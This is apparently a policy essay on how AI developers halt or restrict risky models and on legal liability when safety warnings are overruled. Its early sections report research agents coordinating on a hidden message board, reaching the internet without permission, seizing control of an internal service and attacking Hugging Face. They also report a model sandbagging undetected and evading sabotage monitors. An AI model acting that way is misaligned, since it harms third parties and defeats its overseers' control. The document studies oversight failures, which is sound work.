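One public delay falls in the period Kolter described. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone a model whose weights anyone could download, because it needed more safety tests. He pointed out that nobody could recall the weights after release, which made a three-week delay worthwhile. The model had been planned for the following week. OpenAI released it on 5 August, after staff had deliberately trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it and judged that it still fell short of the company's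 "High" threshold. Nobody has said whether this delay was one of the committee's two requests.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

The SSC's requests were about releases, but the Hugging Face incident began during testing. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the models before they broke into another company's systems.

The earliest case was in late May 2026, when an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate when they should have been working separately. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

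On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They also found agents using a shared internal service as a message board, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Their conclusion is understandable, because signs of hacking in a hacking test may just mean that the test is working. But agents were also communicating in a way nobody had approved. Stopping would have caused little disruption, since the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

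Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and crashed it. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. Staff rebuilt it with new protections, incidentally erasing the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, after a pause of about two days that happened only because the service had crashed.

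The decision to resume is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. By then, OpenAI knew that its models had taken over part of its own infrastructure. The repairs blocked the methods the agents had used but did nothing about the models' tendency to look for others. The responders of 27 June had found the message board, but eight days later the people in charge apparently didn't know about it. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart.

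By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR couldn't explain why so many runs ended then, but it can't have been because OpenAI had noticed the attack.

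Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for a week.

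Stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym within about a day of the alert. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the prototype and closely related models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version it had missed. OpenAI evidently didn't have a complete list of where these models were running, and without one, even a chief executive's order to stop everything would have been slow to take effect.

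### Whether someone should have stopped the test

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. The lawyers at Not For Private Gain go further and argue that OpenAI's own details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes the response.

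The independent investigation can't settle this, because it covered what the agents did, not OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. The only detailed account of the 27 June decision comes from OpenAI, whose staff made it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

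According to that account, no executive overruled anybody. The people who responded to the alert investigated it and, on 27 June, advised letting the test continue. This is evidence against the view that giving security staff the power to stop is enough. It also weakens the idea that launch dates are the main problem, since the prototype didn't have a launch date.

A better rule, requiring responders to show that the activity was harmless before the test could continue, might still have helped. Under that rule, the message board alone should have been enough to stop the test. OpenAI later adopted such a rule for its most serious alerts. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because OpenAI ran the new system on an incident whose details it already knew.

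### How the Astra delay began

OpenAI acted much faster when it began to suspect that Astra was dangerous. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company based this on a few days of internal test results and on experts' assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and ordered monitoring of every use of the model as an agent.

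OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI began applying stricter safeguards while that was still only a possibility. It took the opposite approach on 27 June, when responders let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI hasn't named the person who ordered the delay. The government doesn't seem to have required it, since a White House official told the news site Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber risks.

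News reports often ran together several different halts that overlapped that summer:

- After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time as they met new security requirements.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra.
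- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

None of these stopped the whole company. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). After the large run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's August post on pacing model development described "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company has never published a total. The only figure it gave was roughly 20% extra computing for monitoring, which is a permanent expense, unlike the two weeks of lost training. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't join in and said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

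### Whether the safeguards or the calendar set Astra's release date

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The two-day gap between Astra's rating and its release is weak evidence that OpenAI hurried. Two days would be far too short to design protections for the most dangerous category of model, but OpenAI had been working on them since at least 7 August, on the assumption that Astra might deserve that rating.

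OpenAI supported its decision with test results. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without the safeguards it has in normal use, attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

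These improvements are large, but whether they are enough depends on how determined an attacker is. If someone makes five attempts, each with the same independent chance of getting past the model's own refusals, at least one would succeed 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters, monitors accounts and bans abusers, so the true figure for Astra could be much lower. Still, an attacker who gets through once may learn how to do it again.

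OpenAI also released its Astra model with limited access to its advanced hacking abilities, as Forlini (2026) reported on 1 September in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. A small group of testers got these abilities first, and people defending computer systems were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Its willingness to inconvenience paying users suggests that it probably cared about more than the release date.

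The critics' best argument is that OpenAI chose its own standard as it went along, since it still hadn't updated its framework. The lawyers at Not For Private Gain describe the protections for Astra as "improvised at the moment of need". On 10 August, days into the delay, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would eventually release the model. That is compatible with waiting for good safeguards, but it suggests OpenAI was deciding when to release Astra rather than whether to.

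OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives another reason for doubt. It acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, monitoring had become less reliable while OpenAI was relying heavily on it to make up for the model's greater abilities.

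Worries about safeguards fairly clearly started the delay, but the evidence doesn't show what ended it. OpenAI never announced the original release date, so outsiders can't say how late Astra was. It also didn't say on 7 August what results would be good enough. If it had said then that Astra must refuse at least 90% of the forbidden requests, the later figure of 91.5% would have meant much more. Later in September, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because that model fell slightly short. This suggests that the company does apply some standard, and publishing it in advance would let others check whether a model meets it.

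### From alarm to stop

OpenAI had a chance to use its new monitoring on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The table compares the timing reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) with that of the July incident.

| | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| From unauthorised internet access to the alert that led to a stop | 11 days | Up to 15 minutes |
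| From that alert to stopping the test or job | About a day | About 2.5 hours |
| Pause that followed | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | 11 days for the most capable models |

Detection had improved greatly in two months, so most of the delay now came after the alert. Nearly nine-tenths of the time between the first query and the stop passed after a person had started checking. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped the agent within about 45 minutes of the first query, but it ran for more than two hours beyond that. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown failed, which would explain at least part of the overrun. OpenAI hasn't said when someone first decided to stop the job, so it's unclear how much time people spent deciding and how much they spent trying to make the stop work.

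OpenAI's Control Room handles the mechanics of a halt. It can stop models within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the models it controls also stop.

The human part can still take much longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With the 35-second shutdown, a stop could take just over an hour even if everyone followed the rules, and making the shutdown instantaneous would shorten that by about 1%.

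OpenAI no longer waits for a person to act on some dangers. If its monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet during training, the system alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. This makes sense because the condition is simple and a mistaken stop does little harm. Automatic stops would work less well for behaviour that is harder to recognise, such as two agents passing each other notes, which OpenAI allows in some tasks and forbids in others.

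According to OpenAI's technical report, anyone the system pages about a severe alert may stop the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams disagree about whether the alert is false, the job should stop, because they haven't ruled out that the alert is real. This is a good arrangement, at least on paper.

It is less clear who may restart a job. That authority matters at least as much as the power to stop one, because the Hugging Face breach followed a restart. In August, OpenAI promised to write clearer rules on who can approve restarts. Its September guidelines require senior reviewers to accept a safety case before a large reinforcement learning run continues, but they might not have applied to ExploitGym, which was a test rather than a training run.

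After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of protection against the same failure. In July, it had resumed testing about two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The September incident seems to have done much less harm, so OpenAI's greater caution probably reflects what it had learned, and perhaps how closely others were now watching it.

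### Restricted releases at other developers

In April 2026, four months before OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It announced the model but said it didn't plan to make it generally available. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

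Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* hadn't required it to restrict the release. The company deserves credit for giving up sales that its own rules allowed. But because the policy didn't require the restriction, nobody inside Anthropic could have cited it to insist on one if the leadership had wanted a general release. Anthropic presented the choice as the company's and didn't say who made it. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, but the larger cost is probably the lost sales, which it hasn't estimated.

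Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI released Astra but withheld its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's approach is safer against people who try to trick the model, because most of them never get access to it. However, it also denies ordinary customers all the model's harmless uses, and it works only if everyone with access protects the model. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

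Microsoft's best-known delay involved Recall, a consumer feature that regularly takes screenshots so that AI can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and outside security researchers soon showed that malware on the computer could read the stored record, which might include passwords and private messages. On 13 June, five days before the first computers with Recall were due on sale, Microsoft pulled the feature from the launch. It redesigned the storage and made Recall generally available in April 2025, ten months late.

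Pavan Davuluri, the executive in charge of Windows, announced the changes to Recall, so the stop came from the product side of the company. Outsiders with a test version exposed the problem, even though Microsoft had recently pledged to put security first and had a final security review. Microsoft hasn't said whether its internal reviewers missed the problem or objected unsuccessfully.

Meta and Google offer looser comparisons. In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from creating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images. Google's reasons were accuracy and bias, not security. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it returned after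 about six months, and then only for some paying customers.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a restriction was justified. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. When OpenAI released the model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have been unnecessary or may have given others time to prepare.

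| Case | Who gave or announced the order | Evidence | How long | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two SSC requests, before May 2026 | The SSC | Not public | Not public | None |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Altman | Need for more safety tests | About three weeks | None |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Test results and experts' assessments | 27 days from warning to release | About 20% more computing where monitored; no total |
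| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | An agent's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, no person named | Thousands of flaws the model found | No general release planned | Up to $100 million in free use; lost sales unknown |
| Recall, 2024–25 | Microsoft's head of Windows | Outside researchers' findings | Ten months | None |

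When companies have named the person behind one of these delays, it was the chief executive or the head of the product. Kolter's two requests are the only ones known to have come from a body outside management, and by his account nobody resisted them. None of these cases shows a security reviewer stopping a launch that the responsible executive still wanted.

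## Who is held responsible when a warning is overridden

An executive who launches a system against a reviewer's advice usually breaks no law. People are held responsible only later, if the launch causes harm and someone outside the company learns of the warning. By then the executive may have moved on, and the CISO, the company and the employee who kept objecting are often easier to hold responsible. An executive who expects one of them to be blamed instead has less reason to listen to advice.

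### Executives

The best-known US case of a chief executive being held personally responsible for weak security involves Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol. In 2018 an employee posted login details for the company's cloud account on a code-sharing site, and hackers used them to mine cryptocurrency on Drizly's servers. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, this alerted Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to security problems that they failed to fix. Two years later a hacker stole personal data about roughly 2.5 million customers.

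The FTC's order covers Rellas as well as Drizly and, according to JD Supra, restricts him for ten years wherever he works. If he becomes chief executive, majority owner or the senior officer responsible for security at a business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there. The announced terms included no fine for him, though each later violation could cost up to $46,517. One of the four commissioners, Christine Wilson, supported the case but objected to naming him because she thought the agency was substituting its own judgement about business priorities for the company's.

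Suppose a retailer's chief executive overruled the CISO and launched an AI agent that leaked customers' records. A regulator following the Drizly case would ask whether the chief executive knew about the flaw and had the power to fix it. The CISO's written warning would show that the chief executive knew. CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable* reports that the complaint also faulted Rellas, Drizly's chief executive, for not delegating security or hiring an executive to run it. The retailer's chief executive would look better than Rellas on that point because the company had a CISO, but worse on knowledge of the flaw. The penalty would probably still be a requirement to run a proper security programme in future, which is a weak deterrent.

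In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. The state's attorney general said they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. The suit concerns a chatbot's effects on people, not a security flaw, but a win for Florida would make it riskier for any chief executive to override a warning.

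The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires the management bodies of organisations in important sectors, such as energy, banking and health, to approve security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for failures. Germany's version, in force since December 2025, makes managers who breach these duties liable to their own organisation for the damage, so a patient whose records leaked could not claim compensation under that provision.

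At a large private hospital in the EU, NIS2 would make the board answerable for whether the AI note-taking tool had adequate protection. If a department head launched the tool over the CISO's objection, the directors couldn't safely plead ignorance, because they are supposed to oversee such risks. As a last resort, the authorities can seek to temporarily bar the chief executive from holding a management role at the hospital. But the ban ends when the hospital fixes the problem, so it is better suited to forcing a repair than to punishing the original decision.

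Under Britain's Senior Managers regime for financial firms, regulators come closer to judging the decision itself. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager, but only if they prove the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

Regulators have applied the regime to a technology launch. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't made sure TSB got enough assurance that its main technology supplier was ready.

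If the insurer with the claims agent were British, its regulators would want to see the CISO's report and what the responsible senior manager did after reading it. Launching with uploads switched off might count as a reasonable step, but launching unchanged because the company had already paid for the advertising probably wouldn't. Abarca's fine was worth about $100,000, half the bonus that tempted the head of claims in the earlier example, so damage to the manager's career is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

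### Security chiefs

US authorities have pursued two security chiefs in cases that other CISOs followed closely. Nobody accused either man of failing to stop a release.

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when hackers stole data about 57 million riders and drivers in 2016. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before he learned of the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

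The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025. Among other things, it rejected the argument that the agreement with the hackers could authorise their access after the fact. Sullivan had told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. A CISO could fairly conclude that telling the chief executive is no defence when the company must give the information to a regulator.

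The other case concerned what SolarWinds told its investors. Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter US government networks in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. According to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025), the SEC alleged that they had misled investors about the company's weaknesses and its response to the attack. It relied partly on internal documents in which Brown and his colleagues discussed the company's security much more frankly than its public statements did.

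A judge threw out most of the SEC's case in July 2024. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), only a narrow set of securities fraud claims about the company's security disclosures survived against Brown. The SEC dropped those on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. It said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was using its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so the dismissal gave other CISOs little assurance.

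American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its CISO would discourage CISOs from documenting vulnerabilities. That would make it harder to hold executives responsible, because a CISO's written warning is usually the best evidence against an executive who ignored it.

New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms, which the state tightened in 2023, give a CISO somewhat better standing. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year and raise serious problems promptly. The board must oversee cyber risk and confirm that management has provided enough resources. The CISO must also approve in writing any substitute for certain required protections. The rules do not give the CISO a veto over a launch.

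Each April the firm must either certify that it materially complied with the rules in the previous year or admit that it didn't and explain how it will fix the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO both sign. If the insurer were licensed in New York and the agent's flaw put it in breach, the CISO could refuse to certify, and the chief executive would have to give the regulator another explanation or admit the breach. This gives the CISO some bargaining power before a launch. But a CISO who opposed the launch, was overruled, and later signed the certificate would share responsibility for it, while the head of claims would not have had to sign.

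### Companies that develop AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written to address severe risks from frontier AI. Developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company, but not from the executive who caused it.

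The law mostly enforces what the company chose to promise. OpenAI relies on its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply and makes one of its US companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance. The lawyers at Not For Private Gain consider this document much weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers external releases, for example, and omits the duty to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

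If Altman overruled the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and released a model, the *Frontier Governance Framework* would require OpenAI to justify the remaining risk in writing. The SAG's recommendation is supposed to inform that justification "as available and appropriate", so an override with a plausible written justification would seem to comply. A company that promised in its framework never to overrule its reviewers would break the law if it did, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

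New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Under the ban, a court could have judged the release itself, and an overruled warning would have been central evidence.

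The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An internal warning that management had read and rejected would be good evidence of intent or negligence. The company pays the fine, and the Act doesn't provide for fining its chief executive.

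The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply, does include a commitment to allocate responsibility, covering everyone from the board to the teams that build models. It calls for those who manage severe risks to have enough staff, money and computing power. Under the code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk and give the people who assess it enough independence. But a company can allocate responsibility without naming an individual, as OpenAI does by giving the oversight role to its Irish subsidiary's board.

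### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fine under SB 53 has become public. The best-known allegation is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could cite its Safety Advisory Group's agreement that the model didn't need the disputed safeguards. That agreement was useful because the company also said it had no definitive way to assess how independently a model can work (Fortune, 2026). If the group had objected and Altman had overruled it, OpenAI would have lost one of its better arguments, so an override can weaken a company's legal defense even where no rule forbids it.

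The Hugging Face attack has led to more serious action by two states. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's safeguards. California then sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks, and that it didn't follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

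California's suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than on SB 53, which fits the attack badly. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and its separate category for models that deceive their developers is also narrow. The suit names OpenAI's company and the OpenAI Foundation but no executive. A judgment could therefore cost the Foundation money, because it was supposed to supervise the company and its Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. The researchers who resumed the tests on 7 July, and whoever approved that decision, would pay nothing.

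The European case is at an earlier stage. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked organisations (three in Anthropic's case). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the formal investigations planned for December could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said on the record only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

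According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even if the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. If the companies' lawyers successfully dispute this, the largest fines available would cover a bad decision to release a model but not a bad decision to continue testing it, as in the Hugging Face case.

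### Staff who object

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its secrets from foreign spies. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. By his account, the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

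The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that his security memo was why it had dismissed him instead of warning him again. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz thought this would amount to retaliation if true. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns hadn't led to his departure.

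In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote a letter asking for better protection and arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Until shortly before then, OpenAI had required departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. AIWI, an AI whistleblower support organisation, records that OpenAI had published a policy against retaliation that April. It also notes a July 2024 complaint to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, with no public sign of how the SEC responded.

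The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 led to a similar dispute. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on the company's commitments to keep its models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

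OpenAI denied that safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. It based them on an investigation into how the three had handled sensitive information, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company didn't say what they had disclosed, only that its work requires a high degree of trust. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

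Outsiders can't settle either case on this evidence. An employee may break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern, and a company may enforce the rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Still, OpenAI has now twice dismissed safety researchers in disputes over what they shared outside the company, and a colleague deciding whether to take a concern to METR would probably take that into account.

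SB 53 now gives some of these employees legal protection. If staff work on the risk of critical safety incidents, a frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule suits disputes like these, where both sides may be partly right. Large developers must also let employees report concerns internally and anonymously.

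The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. A security engineer at an ordinary company that uses AI isn't covered and must rely on more general employment law. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers workers more broadly and, in limited circumstances, protects those who go public.

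In 2018 British regulators also fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written a critical anonymous letter about a colleague he had hired. The fine was nearly eight times the one Abarca received for his part in the TSB launch.

### Whether liability makes advice enough

A security team might not need a veto if executives and companies were held responsible for bad launches, because the executive would then take the CISO's advice out of self-interest. In the insurer's case, the main ways to hold them responsible were a signed risk acceptance and a larger bill after a breach.

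Penalties deter a decision-maker from overriding a warning only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from launching. The expected penalty is roughly the chance that someone discovers the override, times the chance that a record proves the decision-maker knew of the danger, times the size of the penalty. In an invented example, a frontier developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would lose $100 million by delaying a model for two weeks, so the expected penalty would have to exceed $100 million.

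A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 wouldn't change the company's decision even if discovery and proof were certain. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. If discovery and proof of the warning each had a 40% chance, the expected fine would be $96 million, slightly less than the cost of waiting. Requiring the company to keep its reviewers' objections might raise the chance of proof to 80%, which would double the expected fine to $192 million. Doubling the maximum fine would do the same, but if the larger fine made reviewers half as likely to write their warnings down, the expected fine would stay at $96 million.

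| Rule | Who bears the penalty | Maximum | When an override would break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order of the Drizly kind | Company and chief executive | Duties for years; fines for later violations | If it leads to unfair or deceptive treatment of customers |
| NIS2 | Organisation; managers under national law | At least €10m or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations | If security measures fall short |
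| UK Senior Managers regime | A named manager; the firm separately | No fixed limit | If the firm breaks a rule and the manager didn't take reasonable steps |
| SB 53 | Developer | $1m per violation | If the published framework forbids it |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | $1m, then $3m | If the published framework forbids it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | 3% of turnover or €15m | If the developer fails to assess or reduce severe risks |

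Current law is weakest at helping authorities find out that a warning was overridden. Developers must report certain serious incidents, but none of these laws requires them to report that an executive overruled a reviewer if nothing went wrong. Authorities therefore depend heavily on employees to come forward, and employees have reason to worry about their jobs. Even a state that can issue subpoenas may struggle to get the facts. California complains that OpenAI answered its demands mainly with public material and redacted messages.

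Legal requirements for record-keeping are a little stronger. New York's financial rules require firms to keep the evidence behind their yearly certificates for five years, and the EU's code calls for developers to document why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But a company can write a persuasive justification for a launch without mentioning that its reviewers disagreed. Requiring companies to preserve the original objection, as federal agencies preserve an assessor's findings, would add very little work.

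Only the EU's fines look large enough to matter to a frontier developer, and the Commission hasn't yet imposed one on the provider of a general-purpose model. Shareholders also bear those fines, while a chief executive who releases a model before competitors do may keep most of the credit. Britain's regime makes a named person answerable, but only in finance, and its fine over the TSB launch was small. Any fine may be too small for the worst outcomes. SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, which is a thousand times its maximum penalty for a violation.
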